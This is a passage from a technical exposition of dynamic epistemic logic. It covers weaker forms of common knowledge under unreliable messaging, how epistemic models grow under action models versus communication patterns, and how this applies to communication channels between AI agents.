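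Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, no practical system can gain common knowledge, because real clocks and networks are never exact. Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, think the definition of common knowledge is at fault. They point out that, by this standard, nothing new said in a video meeting is common knowledge when the meeting ends, because internet delays vary.

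In the previous section, a single post on a shared channel made p common knowledge because we modelled it as one *posted* event for everybody, which assumed the simultaneity that common knowledge needs. Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Lerouvillois (2025) explain in *Axiomatisation for an asynchronous epistemic logic with sending and receiving messages* that an event in standard dynamic epistemic logic is the instantaneous reception of a message by some or all of the agents.

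### Weaker forms that agents can reach

Common knowledge of φ is a solution for X of the equation

X = E(φ ∧ X).

That is, X holds exactly when everyone knows both φ and X. The equation has other solutions, including any contradiction. Common knowledge is the weakest solution, meaning that all the others imply it. Halpern and Moses define weaker forms of common knowledge by replacing E, "everyone knows", with something easier to achieve. Others developed probabilistic common knowledge, which follows the same pattern.

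| Form | What replaces "everyone knows" | What it lets the agents do | What is enough to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a time bound ε | everyone comes to know at some point in the same interval of length ε | act within ε of one another | a broadcast that reaches everyone, with arrival times at most ε apart |
| Eventual | everyone knows at some time or other | all act sooner or later if any of them does | a broadcast that is sure to reach everyone, with no limit on the delay |
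| Timestamped | everyone knows when its own clock reads T | each act at T on its own clock | a message that names T and is sure to arrive before then |
| Probabilistic | everyone gives it a probability of at least q | act together with high probability | a message that very probably arrives |

Agents don't have to wait for the time-bounded form, because an agent that receives the broadcast knows at once that all the others receive it within ε of that moment, and that they know the same about everyone else.

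Even eventual common knowledge depends on guaranteed delivery. Halpern and Moses prove that if messages can get lost, no plan under which the generals ever attack can guarantee that when one attacks, the other eventually will too. This remains true if every message happens to arrive and the acknowledgements go on forever. In that run, every finite level of "everyone will eventually know" holds, but eventual common knowledge does not. The equation is therefore a stricter definition here than an infinite list of levels.

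The strength of timestamped common knowledge depends on how well the agents' clocks are synchronized. If the clocks all agree, it is ordinary common knowledge at time T. If they differ by at most ε, it gives time-bounded common knowledge, and if each clock is guaranteed only to read T at some point, it gives eventual common knowledge. The "clock" can also be a count of rounds, which is useful for programs that work in phases.

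Gonczarowski and Moses tie knowledge to events instead of times. On their definition, a message's content is common knowledge between sender and receiver if the sender, when sending it, knows that the receiver, when receiving it, will know the content and know that the sender knew it when sending, and so on. This requires that sending and receiving either both happen or both fail to happen, but the time between them does not matter. In their example, two generals want to attack at sundown if conditions are right, and each needs at least an hour to prepare. Around noon, one sends the other an emissary, who is sure to arrive but may take one to two hours. The generals do not have ordinary common knowledge in time to prepare, but the first can safely start preparing when the emissary leaves, and the second when the emissary arrives.

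### Settling for high probability

For the probabilistic form, suppose a sends b a single message saying that the build passed, and both know it has a 99% chance of arriving. If it arrives, b knows the build passed, a is 99% sure that b knows, and b knows that a is 99% sure. At every further level, each agent is at least 99% sure of the level below. Adding an acknowledgement can leave a less sure. If a expects one and gets nothing, either the message or the acknowledgement was lost. If each has a 99% chance of arriving, these are almost equally likely, so a is only about 50% sure that b knows.

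Agents can also choose at random when they do not know how likely messages are to arrive. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum analyse an algorithm by George Varghese and Nancy Lynch that runs for R rounds. One process secretly picks a whole number k from 1 to R and includes it in its messages. Each process tracks its "information level". It reaches level 1 when it knows that every process favours attacking, level 2 when it knows that every process has reached level 1, and so on. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that this level equals the depth of the process's nested knowledge. At the end, a process attacks only if it knows k and its level is at least k.

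The levels of two processes never differ by more than one, so the processes disagree only if their levels differ and k equals the higher one. The chance of that is at most 1/R, provided that the losses do not depend on k. Reducing the risk to 1% takes 100 rounds.

Lehnherr and Rajsbaum also prove that no algorithm can do better, using a chain of runs from one where no messages arrive to one where all of them do. The chance that a process attacks must be 0 in the first run and 1 in the last. For any two neighboring runs, some process can't tell them apart, so it is equally likely to attack in both. Within a single run, two processes' chances of attacking can differ by no more than the probability that they disagree. The chance of attacking can therefore rise only in small steps along the chain, and R rounds allow too few steps to get from 0 to 1 if the probability of disagreement is below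 1/R.

### What the channels between AI agents can deliver

AI agents communicate through several kinds of channels. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agents, subagents report their results to a main agent, while members of a team message each other directly and share a task list.

**Direct messages.** A message between agents is usually a network request, which can fail. For example, the agent service of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, can reject a request while a session is starting up or shutting down, so the sender has to try again. Google's Agent2Agent standard allows for updates to agents that have been disconnected. If the sender is sure to keep trying until the message gets through, the two agents can reach eventual common knowledge, or the time-bounded form if delivery has a known time limit. If the sender may give up, the agents get one level of knowledge for each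 message that arrives, or the probabilistic form of common knowledge. The message must also become part of the receiving agent's local state, and the agent may not have read it yet when the server confirms receipt.

With more than two agents, it matters who can see the list of recipients. In *Common Knowledge in Email Exchanges*, Sietsma and Apt (2011) assume that communication is synchronous. The sender and the listed recipients of an email then gain common knowledge that it was sent. Each blind-copied recipient shares with the sender common knowledge that this group has that common knowledge, but is not part of the group. Sietsma and Apt prove that sending emails to more and more new recipients never creates common knowledge among all of them. So if a tells b the result and then tells c separately, neither b nor c learns that the other knows it. Agent a can avoid this by sending both of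 them one message that shows both names.

**An orchestrator that relays to all.** If a main agent passes every message on to all the others, the agents can reach time-bounded common knowledge, provided that every relayed message arrives, the arrival times differ by no more than a known limit, and both facts are already common knowledge. Without the last condition, each agent may learn what the message says but not that the others know it, like the muddy children if their father had spoken to each of them alone. If relayed messages can get lost, the orchestrator can collect acknowledgements and announce that everyone has the message. This adds a level of knowledge, but the announcement can get lost too.

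An orchestrator can also run the agents in numbered rounds. If every agent is sure to reach round 5, and to have read everything from round 4 by then, the agents have timestamped common knowledge of what happened in round 4, with "the start of round 5" as the timestamp. They do not have to start the round at the same moment, so this form suits agents that work at different speeds. If subagents only report to a main agent, it may learn everything they have found out between them, but they learn nothing about one another.

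**A shared document or log.** Halpern and Moses note that if processors' knowledge consists of whatever is currently in a common memory, then what the group knows together, what everyone knows and what is common knowledge are all the same. AI agents that share a document don't meet this condition, because each one has in its context only what it last read of it.

Balbiani and colleagues model this kind of channel by separating sending from receiving. Messages go out to everyone, and each agent reads them in order, at its own pace. An agent that has read the first message does not know whether the others have. But the model assumes that agents never consider that others may have read further than they have. If a has read the first message and b has read nothing, b is certain that a has read nothing. This assumption would be a bad one for a real log, where agents should allow for others being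 ahead of them.

The kind of common knowledge a log can produce depends on when the agents read it. If each agent is sure to read every entry at some point, the entries become eventual common knowledge. If each agent is sure to read every new entry within ten minutes, the entries become time-bounded common knowledge, with a bound of ten minutes. Full common knowledge requires a shared clock and a deadline. Halpern and Pass (2017), in *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of the Blockchain Protocol*, give the example of a contract that comes into force at noon if the attorneys have all the signatures by 11:30. If it is already common knowledge that messages from the attorneys take at most five minutes, it is common knowledge at noon that the contract is in force.

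Common knowledge is harder to achieve when each agent has its own copy of the log, as in a blockchain, where an entry can even disappear from a copy later. Halpern and Pass show that two guarantees are needed. The first is that once enough later entries follow an entry in one honest agent's copy, that entry is in every honest agent's copy for good. With only this guarantee, b's copy could contain the entry but stop growing, and b would never find out that the entry is permanent. The second guarantee prevents this by requiring that within a time Δ, every honest agent's copy is at least as long as any honest agent's copy is now. Together, the two give a time-bounded form of common knowledge that also covers agents who join later. Bitcoin's protocol provides both only with high probability.

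In *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025), language-model agents write code together using a shared document. The software guarantees that all copies of the document will end up identical. Updates take a median of 50 milliseconds to spread, and 200 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. To claim a task, an agent writes its name next to it, waits 50 milliseconds and looks again. If its name is still there, the agent starts work.

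With these delays, this does not guarantee that no two agents take the same task, although Pugachev presents it as a guarantee. A rival's claim may still be on its way when the agent looks again, so both agents can see their own names and start work before the copies agree. To be safe, an agent would have to wait for twice the longest possible delay, because a rival may write its name just before the first agent's claim reaches it, and the rival's claim can then take just as long to get back. If delays have no upper limit, no wait is long enough.

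Nobody has established which of these forms AI agents rely on in practice. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024) calls it an open question whether generative AI agents coordinate through common knowledge, and how far they depend on weaker kinds of group knowledge. *Who Knows Who Knows?* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes studying this with a setup in which several language-model agents have to agree about a key and a door by talking to each other.

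## How fast do the models grow as messages accumulate?

We need an up-to-date epistemic model to work out which of these kinds of knowledge a group has. Product update gives a new model after every message, but it may be larger than the old one. So far, the models of the build have had at most eight worlds and covered at most three messages.

Three quantities can grow, and they are easy to confuse:

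- the number of worlds in the epistemic model;
- the number of events in the action model;
- the length of the preconditions.

*Changing agents and ascribing beliefs in dynamic epistemic logic* (2022) measures the two models separately and includes the preconditions in the size of the action model. Links also take up space. With |W| worlds, each agent can have up to |W|² links, so doubling the number of worlds can quadruple the number of links.

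The three quantities don't have to grow together. Sending the ten-bit status code over an unreliable channel needs 1,025 events, but the update only doubles the number of worlds, from 1,024 to 2,048. Each starting world corresponds to one code, and only two events can happen in it, since either the true code arrives or the message is lost. Every precondition is still a short statement about ten bits.

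### Counting the worlds

Since each new world pairs an old world with an event that can happen there, we can count the new worlds by going through the old ones, counting the events that can happen in each, and adding up:

|W′| = Σ_{w ∈ W} |{e ∈ E : M, w ⊨ pre(e)}|

This count is exact. A world where k events can happen becomes k worlds, so it disappears if k = 0 and remains a single world if k = 1.

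No world can split into more than |E| worlds, so one update gives at most |W| × |E|. Repeating the update n times with the same action model gives at most

|W| × |E|ⁿ

worlds. The reason is easiest to see in the notation of *On the Role of Postconditions in Dynamic First-Order Epistemic Logic* (2022), where a world after n updates is a "history" w e₁ … eₙ, made up of an initial world and the n events that followed. There are |W| choices for the initial world and at most |E| for each event. If the action models differ from message to message, their numbers of events take the place of the n factors of |E|.

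The bound is often far too high. For the status code, it allows 1,024 × 1,025 = 1,049,600 worlds after one message, about 500 times the true number. The true number depends on how many events can happen in the same world, which varies with the kind of message.

### Which messages add worlds?

A broadcast never adds worlds. Its action model has one event, so each old world either survives or disappears.

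A delivery that everyone sees doesn't add worlds either, if its possible contents exclude one another. The encrypted result that c watched reach b was a delivery of this kind, with only one possible event in each world. *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) relies on the same fact for updates that make agents give up a belief. Those updates also keep the same worlds and change only the links.

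*Communication Pattern Logic* (Castañeda, van Ditmarsch and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with more events. Anne knows whether one fact is true, Bill knows whether another is, and they tell each other. There are four worlds and four possible exchanges, but each exchange can happen in only one world, so the result has four worlds rather than the sixteen the bound would allow. A round in which all messages fail adds no worlds either, if everyone knows they failed.

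The possible contents do have to be mutually exclusive. Suppose c cannot tell whether the encrypted message reports that the build passed or that the security scan found nothing. In a world where both reports are true, a could have sent either one, so that world splits in two.

A message that may get lost doubles the number of worlds, because it could be lost in every world where it could be delivered. Uncertainty about whether a message was read can also double the number. In an example from *Dynamic Proof Theory for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026), Anne may have read a letter that would tell her whether p is true, and Bob does not know whether she has. Both possibilities exist in each of the two initial worlds, which makes four worlds.

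Messages that others don't notice can have nearly the same effect. In *Consistent Update Synthesis via Privatized Beliefs*, Schlögl, Kuznets and Cignarale (2024) describe a case where agent a repeatedly receives a private message that p is true, while agent b believes each time that nothing has happened. The message can arrive only in worlds where p is true, but "nothing happens" is possible in every world. Each message therefore doubles the number of worlds where p is true and leaves a single world where p is false, so N worlds become 2N − 1. Two worlds become three, then five, then nine, and 1,025 after ten messages.

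| Message | Events that can happen in each world | Number of worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | none or one | stays the same or falls |
| Delivery that everyone sees, with exclusive contents | one | stays the same |
| A further acknowledgement in a chain | two at each end of the chain, one elsewhere | grows by two |
| Message that may get lost | two | doubles |
| Message that others do not notice | two where its content is true, one elsewhere | at most doubles |

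Some of this growth is easy to undo. In the example of Schlögl and colleagues, no chain of links leads from the actual world to most of the new worlds, so they don't affect what anyone believes there. Deleting them leaves three worlds, however often a receives the message. Other worlds are duplicates. If a sends b the same build result ten times over a bad channel and never gets a reply, product update gives 2,048 worlds. The only differences that matter are whether the build passed and whether at least one copy arrived, so contraction reduces the number to four.

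In other cases the new worlds are all different. Suppose agent a has ten separate test results, each a pass or a fail, and agent b knows none of them. The model starts with 1,024 worlds. Agent a sends each result in its own message, and any message may get lost. Each message doubles the number of worlds, so after ten messages there are 1,048,576. None of these worlds are duplicates, because any two with the same test results differ in which results b knows.

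In this example, agent a sent new information in every message. The number of worlds can also grow exponentially when two agents have only one bit each and keep telling each other what they have heard.

### Two agents and a shared page

Suppose agents a and b each run their own build, and each knows its own result but not the other's. They communicate through a shared page on which each has its own line. In every round they start a fresh page, and each agent writes down everything it has learned so far and then reads the whole page. This is called a full-information protocol because the agents always pass on everything they have learned.

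The agents work at their own speeds, so we don't know who will write first. There are three possible schedules:

| Schedule | What a reads | What b reads |
|---|---|---|
| *a first*: a writes and reads, then b does | only its own line | both lines |
| *together*: both write, then both read | both lines | both lines |
| *b first*: b writes and reads, then a does | both lines | only its own line |

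Each schedule has a communication graph for that round, with an arrow from a to b if b read what a wrote. There are four such graphs for two agents, but the one without arrows cannot occur here, because the agent that writes last finds the other's line already there when it reads. An agent that reads both lines cannot tell whether the other agent did too.

Computer scientists call this kind of round an immediate snapshot. It leaves out some of the ways reading and writing could overlap, but Goubault, Ledent and Rajsbaum (2018) explain in *A Simplicial Complex Model for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* that this doesn't change which tasks the agents can carry out. Repeating the round gives a standard model of programs that share a memory, run at arbitrary speeds and may crash.

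At the start there are four worlds. We write 10 for the world where a's build passed and b's failed, and so on:

```
   11 ——— a ——— 10
   |             |
   b             b
   |             |
   01 ——— a ——— 00
```

All three schedules are possible in every world, so the first round gives 4 × 3 = 12 worlds. World 11 splits into the three in the middle of this row:

```
   (10, a first) —a— (11, a first) —b— (11, together) —a— (11, b first) —b— (01, b first)
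```

The links follow from what each agent read:

- If a wrote first, it learned nothing about b's build, so a still cannot tell 11 from 10.
- If b read both lines, it knows both results but not whether a read both lines too, so b cannot tell *a first* from *together*.
- For the same reason, a cannot tell *together* from *b first*.
- If b wrote first, b still cannot tell 11 from 01.

The other three worlds split in the same way, so the square becomes a ring of twelve worlds in which a's links and b's links alternate.

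The next round does the same to the ring. Each world in it has one neighbour that a cannot rule out and a different one that b cannot rule out. An agent that reads both lines combines the information of both, which leaves only one possible world from before the round. An agent that reads only its own line still has the uncertainty it had before. Each world therefore splits into a row of three again, and the rows join up into a ring three times as long. Castañeda, Rosenblueth and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the Update Expressivity of Communication Patterns and Action Models*, prove by induction that this continues for any number of rounds. After r rounds, there are

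4 × 3ʳ

worlds: 36 after two rounds, and 236,196 after ten.

The models keep growing even though there are only two results to learn and at least one agent knows both after one round. They grow because each round leaves at least one agent unsure what the other read. That agent may find out in the next round, but then a new uncertainty of the same kind arises.

### Why contraction does not help

Castañeda and colleagues note that the 36-world model is already minimal, meaning it contains no duplicates. We can check this by measuring distances around the ring. After two rounds, nine worlds in a row have both builds passing. An a-link connects the first of these to a world where b's build failed. Each of the nine is a different distance from the nearest such world, from one step for the first to nine steps for the ninth, because going the other way round the ring always takes longer.

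Duplicate worlds would have the same distance, because bisimulation matches every step from one world with a step from the other. All nine distances are different, so no two of these worlds are duplicates. The same argument works for the other three rows, and worlds in different rows differ in the results. The argument also works after any number of rounds, since only the length of the rows changes. Contraction therefore can't remove any of the 236,196 worlds that exist after ten rounds.

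The distances correspond to levels of knowledge. In the first world of the row, a does not know that b's build passed. In the second, a knows that it passed, but b does not know that a knows. Each further step adds a level, so after two rounds some worlds differ only in whether a statement of modal depth 4 is true.

### Three agents

With three agents, a schedule is a way of dividing them into groups that take turns. The members of a group all write at the same time and then all read at the same time. We can count the schedules by the number of groups:

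- If the agents go one at a time, there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders.
- If two of them go together and one goes alone, there are three choices for the one that goes alone, which can go before or after the pair. This gives 3 × 2 = 6 schedules.
- If all three go together, there is only one schedule.

That makes 13 possible orders. Any two of them differ in which lines at least one agent reads. For example, if a goes first and then b and c go together, a reads one line and the others each read three. If b goes before c instead, b reads only two.

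If each of the three agents has its own build, there are eight initial worlds, and all 13 schedules are possible in each of them. The number of worlds after r rounds is therefore 8 × 13ʳ:

| Rounds | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 12 | 104 |
| 2 | 36 | 1,352 |
| 3 | 108 | 17,576 |
| 5 | 972 | 2,970,344 |
| 10 | 236,196 | 1,102,867,934,792 |

Adding a fourth agent raises the number of schedules to 75 and the number of initial worlds to 16, so the model has 90,000 worlds after two rounds.

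The modeller can instead put all of these worlds into the initial model. *Models of fault-tolerant distributed computation via dynamic epistemic logic* (Goubault and Rajsbaum, 2017) does this for agents that have no private results, so the schedule is the only thing they can learn. The initial model has one world for each schedule of all N rounds, which makes 13ᴺ worlds for three agents, and no agent can tell any of these worlds apart. The action model has one event for each world, and that event can happen only in that world. The update then adds no worlds, but only because the modeller has listed every possible future in advance.

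### How large does the action model have to be?

An action model for two agents needs more than three events, even though there are only three schedules. Like "the message arrived" in the earlier example, an event such as "both agents read both lines" can happen in every world, so b does not learn from it what a's line said.

Goubault and colleagues solve this by giving each initial world its own copy of every schedule. Each copy's precondition is true only in that world. With two agents there are 4 worlds × 3 schedules = 12 events, and with three agents there are 8 × 13 = 104. An agent's relation links two events if the agent has read the same lines with the same contents in both.

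These are also the numbers of worlds after one round, because each event can happen in exactly one world and so produces exactly one new world. The links between the new worlds also match those between the events. An agent always reads its own line, so if it cannot tell two events apart, it could not tell the two old worlds apart either. The action model therefore has the same structure as the epistemic model it is meant to produce. Velázquez and colleagues object that one has to know the resulting model before writing down the action model. They also point out that each round needs a new action model of this kind, and that the number of events grows exponentially. For two agents, the tenth round needs 236,196 events.

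This matters little for Goubault and colleagues, who wanted to find out which tasks a group of agents can carry out. They prove, for example, that one such round is not enough for the agents to agree on one of their initial values. A proof like that can describe an action model without listing its events, but a program that tracks what agents know would have to list them.

Castañeda and colleagues show that the program can't save space by reusing the twelve events of the first round in the second, because some of the links would be wrong. The number of worlds would be right, since three of the events can happen in each of the twelve worlds. But suppose that both builds passed and that a read both lines in the first round. Agent a doesn't yet know whether b also read both. If a reads b's line in the second round, it should find out, because b writes down everything it has learned. But the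 preconditions of the twelve events mention only the results of the builds, so in the updated model a learns again that b's build passed and still doesn't know what b read in the first round.

### Six events with long preconditions

Velázquez and colleagues found a way to keep the number of events constant for two agents with one bit each. It works because the worlds form a ring and their number is always even, so we can go round the ring and put them alternately into two groups. Neighbours are then in different groups, and both agents can tell apart any two worlds in the same group.

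The action model has six events, three for each group, with one for each schedule. An agent that reads both lines can tell which group an event belongs to. It needs no other information, because it only has to choose between the actual world and one neighbour, which is in the other group. An agent that reads only its own line cannot tell the groups apart.

All events for the same group have the same precondition, which says that the world belongs to that group. In the first round this is simple. One group consists of the worlds where the two builds had the same result, and the other of the worlds where the results were different. In the second round, the precondition for one of the groups is already more complicated:

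- either the results are the same and one of the agents does not know the other's result,
- or the results are different and both agents know both.

By the third round, the preconditions together have to distinguish 18 worlds from the 18 others. Velázquez and colleagues build each precondition by describing every world in the group, and their formulas grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

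A cleverer way of writing the formulas would not prevent this. After r rounds, each row of worlds with the same results has 3ʳ worlds in it. A statement of modal depth d can depend only on worlds at most d steps away. Near the middle of a long row, every world within that distance has the same results, so all statements of depth d have the same truth value in a world and in its neighbour. But neighbours belong to different groups, and the preconditions have to tell them apart. To separate the middle world from the ones next to it, a precondition needs a depth of at least

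(3ʳ − 1) / 2.

The formula's depth is 1 for the second round, 4 for the third and 9,841 for the tenth, and a formula is always at least as long as it is deep. Castañeda and colleagues use the middle of these rows to prove more generally that no single action model, however many events it has, is correct for every round.

The six-event action model still requires knowing the answer in advance, because Velázquez and colleagues had to know the shape of each ring before they could write the preconditions for the next round. They found no similar family of action models for three agents, and expect one to be even harder to find for agents that start with more than two possible values.

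## Does the growth come from action models or from the agents' uncertainty?

The shared page works the same way in every round, but its action models need either more events or longer preconditions as the rounds go by. Velázquez and colleagues attribute this to the format of action models. Each event has to specify a message's content, and agents that pass on everything have more to say in every round. The researchers therefore looked for a way to describe messages without specifying their content.

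### Recording who hears from whom

Their solution, the communication pattern model, replaces ordinary events with communication graphs. Castañeda and colleagues later reduced it to its simplest form, a communication pattern, which has no preconditions and is just the set of graphs that might occur in a round. Every graph has an arrow from each agent to itself, because agents keep what they already know.

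Under the update rule, senders always pass on everything they know, so b learns from a's message exactly which worlds a considers possible. Afterwards, b can tell two worlds apart if either a or b could before.

Let G(a) be the set of agents that a hears from in graph G, including a itself. Updating an epistemic model M with a pattern R gives a new model, M ⊙ R:

- **Worlds.** The new worlds are all the pairs (w, G) of a world w of M and a graph G in R.
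- **Links.** Agent a's relation links (w, G) to (w′, G′) if and only if G(a) = G′(a) and no agent in G(a) can tell w from w′ in M.
- **Facts.** A basic fact is true at (w, G) if and only if it was true at w.

So what a knows after a round depends on what the agents it heard from knew together before it. That gives patterns their own version of the fourth reduction axiom, with distributed knowledge on the right:

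[G] K_a φ ↔ the conjunction of D_G(a) [G′] φ for every graph G′ in R with G′(a) = G(a)

When a sends b the build result over an unreliable channel, the pattern has two graphs: *arrived*, with an arrow from a to b, and *lost*, without one. Pairing each graph with each of the two starting worlds, w and v, gives four pairs.

- Agent a hears only from itself in both graphs, so it cannot tell *arrived* from *lost*. It can still tell w from v.
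- If the message is lost, b hears only from itself. Agent b could not tell w from v before, and still cannot.
- If the message arrives, b also hears from a. Since a can tell w from v, now b can too.

```
   (w, arrived) ——— a ——— (w, lost) ——— b ——— (v, lost) ——— a ——— (v, arrived)
```

The action model with three events produced this same chain. Two graphs are enough here for any message, because the new rule for links lets b learn the content. The ten-bit status code needs two graphs instead of 1,025 events, although the update still produces 2,048 worlds.

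Because the rule pools information, it can give the wrong result on a model already contracted in the ordinary way. In the earlier example, a and b each hold a random bit, p means that the bits are different, and contraction reduces four worlds to two. If a now sends b everything it knows, b learns p in the four-world model but not in the contracted one. Castañeda and colleagues prove that pattern updates are safe with the stricter kind of bisimulation, which preserves distributed knowledge.

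### One description for every round

For the shared page, the pattern has three graphs, one for each schedule. The same three are possible in every round, whatever happened before. Computer scientists call such a system oblivious. Velázquez and colleagues prove that if the agents in an oblivious system always send everything they know, one pattern is correct for all rounds. It links two worlds for an agent exactly when the agent's local state is the same in both, however often we apply it. The space needed to describe the messages therefore doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

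"Constant" here means that it does not change with the number of rounds, though it does grow with the number of agents. If any message between any two agents might get lost, there are 4 graphs for two agents, 64 for three and 4,096 for four.

The epistemic model grows as before. Since a pattern has no preconditions, each update multiplies the number of worlds by exactly the number of graphs. After ten rounds, three graphs still describe the messages, but the ring has 236,196 worlds, and contraction can't remove any of them.

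For the shared page, the growth in events came from the action models, and the growth in worlds comes from the agents' uncertainty. A program that looks up what agent a knows about b in the full model still has to build the whole ring.

Some questions don't require the ring, however. *Pattern Models*, a doctoral thesis by Velázquez Cervantes (2024), gives a test for whether agents can ever agree on one of their starting values. To agree on a value, they need common knowledge that somebody started with it. They can't have that knowledge if chains of links connect every world to one where nobody started with that value. The test uses only the initial model and the pattern, and if they pass, the worlds stay connected in every later round. The shared page passes because an agent that goes first learns nothing, so its old links survive. No number of rounds can therefore guarantee that the agents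 agree.

Removing the *together* schedule lets two agents agree after a single round by choosing the value of whoever wrote first. In each remaining schedule, one agent reads only its own line and knows that the other has read both.

### When the past limits what can happen next

Velázquez Cervantes considers a system that is not oblivious, in which the connection between two agents can fail in either direction. At most one direction can fail in each round, and a failed direction stays broken. In the first round, the possible graphs are the same three as for the shared page. From the second round on, both messages can also fail to arrive, but only if one direction was already broken.

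The graphs now need preconditions to prevent broken connections from working again, and these preconditions change from round to round. The preconditions in the original 2021 construction were wrong, and the thesis corrects them. The preconditions can also grow exponentially with the number of rounds, so the constant-space result does not carry over.

The agents send just as many messages here as with the shared page, but there are fewer possible histories, so the number of worlds grows much more slowly. Each starting world has three possible histories after one round, seven after two, and 1 + r(r + 1) after r rounds, because a history is determined by when each direction failed, if it did. With four starting worlds, that makes 444 worlds after ten rounds, compared with 236,196 for the shared page.

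### Why no single action model works for every round

Could a better-designed action model do what the three graphs do? Castañeda and colleagues compared the two formats in 2023. They call an action model and a pattern equivalent if updating with either one always gives results that are bisimilar in the stricter sense.

For a single round, they can translate any pattern into an action model. Each event combines a graph with a complete list of which basic facts are true, and this list is the event's precondition. An agent cannot tell two events apart if it hears from the same agents in both and the facts belonging to those agents are the same. With |R| graphs and |P| basic facts, the action model has

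|R| × 2^|P|

events. For the shared page with one build each, that is 3 × 2² = 12, the same twelve events as before. For the ten-bit code, it is 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048, which is more than the minimum of 1,025 because the translation has a separate "lost" event for each code.

The translation requires that an agent's own facts determine what it can tell apart. This is true at the start, when each agent knows only its own build result. It stops being true after one round because the basic facts don't include what an agent has read, so the twelve events fail in the second round.

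Castañeda and colleagues prove that no finite action model works in every round, using the same limit on modal depth as the argument about the six events. Suppose one did work, and let d be the greatest modal depth of its preconditions.

1. Run the shared page for n rounds, choosing n so that 3ⁿ is greater than 2(d + 1). The ring now has long rows of worlds with the same build results. Take the world m in the middle of a row, and its neighbour m′, which a cannot tell from m but b can.
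2. Both are more than d steps from the nearest world with different results, so the same events can happen in both.
3. The action model must have an event for *together* and an event for *b first* that a cannot tell apart, since a reads both lines in either case. Both events can happen in m, and so also in m′.
4. Product update now links (m, *together*) to (m′, *b first*) for a, because a can tell neither the worlds nor the events apart.
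5. This link is wrong. In both cases, a has just read everything b knows, and b could tell m from m′.

The wrong links act as shortcuts through the ring. They put some worlds closer than they should be to a world with different results, so some statements about knowledge get the wrong truth value. For example, if the preconditions go up to depth 100, the action model fails by the sixth round.

A shorter proof needs only one lossy message but assumes infinitely many basic facts. A finite action model can mention only finitely many of them. Let q be one that it does not mention, and suppose that a knows whether q is true and b does not. If two worlds differ only in q, the same events can happen in both, so b cannot learn whether q is true from a's message. The pattern with *arrived* and *lost* avoids this problem because it does not mention any facts.

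### What patterns cannot express

Patterns are limited too, because they cannot represent an agent sharing only part of what it knows. Suppose agent a knows the results of both a build and a security scan, and tells agent b only about the build. In a pattern, b learns both results if there is an arrow from a to b, and neither if there isn't. An action model can represent this case with two events, one for each possible build result, neither of which mentions the scan.

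Announcements from outside the group are also hard to model with patterns that have no preconditions. Suppose that a and b each know only their own build result, and a supervisor tells them that at least one build passed. The announcement rules out the world where both failed, but a pattern without preconditions can't rule out any world. If the agents instead tell each other everything, they learn both results, which is more than the supervisor told them.

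Castañeda and colleagues (2022) point out that the muddy children puzzle meets neither condition. The father is not one of the agents in the model, and "I don't know whether I am muddy" is only part of what a child knows. A child who told the others everything would have to say whose foreheads were muddy, which would end the puzzle at once.

Patterns are also limited by the number of possible graphs. Two agents have only four, so a single pattern can turn four worlds into at most sixteen. Two rounds of the shared page produce 36 different worlds, so no single pattern has the effect of two rounds. Action models don't have this problem, since two in a row always have the same effect as their composition, which is a single action model.

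Each format can thus produce updates that the other can't, and Castañeda and colleagues call the two incomparable. This applies to patterns in their simple form. The 2021 version kept the preconditions of action models and the links between events, so it includes every action model as a special case. It can describe partial disclosure, but the modeller must again write out the possible contents.

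Velázquez Cervantes uses graphs with preconditions to get around the limits in another way. The modeller adds one artificial agent for each event of an action model. These agents know nothing, and a real agent hears from particular ones depending on what it has noticed about the event. The modeller deletes them after the update. This method reproduces the effect of any action model, but it saves nothing because it needs an extra agent for every event.

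### What changes if the model keeps a history

The 2023 comparison also considers models that use basic facts to record what the agents have read. After each round, a new fact about each agent records whom it has heard from and what those agents had heard by then. Suppose a goes first in the first round and b goes first in the second. Agent b's record then shows that it read both lines in the first round and only its own in the second. Agent a's record includes b's first-round record, because a read b's line in the second round.

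With these records, an agent's own facts always determine what it can tell apart, so the translation into an action model works again in every round. The preconditions no longer need deep nesting, because a statement about what an agent has read now has depth 0. Composing the action models for n rounds gives a single action model with the same effect as applying all n in sequence. Under these conditions, action models can produce every update that patterns can, and some that patterns can't.

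The action models are still large. In the second round of the shared page, with two build results and four possible records, the formula gives 3 × 2⁶ = 192 events. In the third round, ten more records are possible, so it gives 3 × 2¹⁶ = 196,608. Most of these events can never happen because their preconditions combine incompatible records. Leaving them out reduces the counts to 36 and 108, again matching the numbers of worlds after those rounds.

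### Agents that summarise or withhold

Few real programs send everything they know in every message. Castañeda, van Ditmarsch and colleagues acknowledge in their slides on *Pattern models* that doing so is not practical in real systems. A version for other protocols appeared in 2024, both in the thesis and in an article by Castañeda, van Ditmarsch and colleagues (2024), also called *Pattern Models*. It covers any deterministic protocol, which the modeller specifies with two functions:

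- one takes an agent's local state and gives the message it sends to each of the others;
- the other takes an agent's local state and the messages it has received, and gives its next local state.

The model stores every agent's local state in every world. After each round, it computes the new local states and links two worlds for an agent if that agent has the same local state in both. This is Halpern and Moses's definition of knowledge, applied one round at a time. In the thesis, the model also stores which graphs have occurred, so it can check directly which ones may come next and needs no preconditions, even for connections that break permanently.

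An agent can now forget. In the simplest example, an agent starts with a 0 or a 1 and moves to the same blank local state either way, so it can no longer tell apart two worlds that it could distinguish before the update. Neither product update nor the simple patterns can represent this, because they never make an agent lose a distinction.

Another of the thesis's protocols shows how much the number of worlds depends on what agents retain. When it is applied to the shared page, each agent keeps only the set of results it has seen, which is {pass}, {fail} or {pass, fail}. It writes this set on the page and adds whatever it reads there to the set. If both builds passed, both agents have {pass} after the first round under all three schedules, so the three corresponding worlds are duplicates. Merging all such duplicates reduces the twelve worlds to eight. There are still eight after ten rounds,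 because no new combinations of local states can arise. The example with 236,196 worlds has the same graphs and number of rounds. But under this protocol, an agent that has seen both a pass and a fail no longer knows which result was its own.

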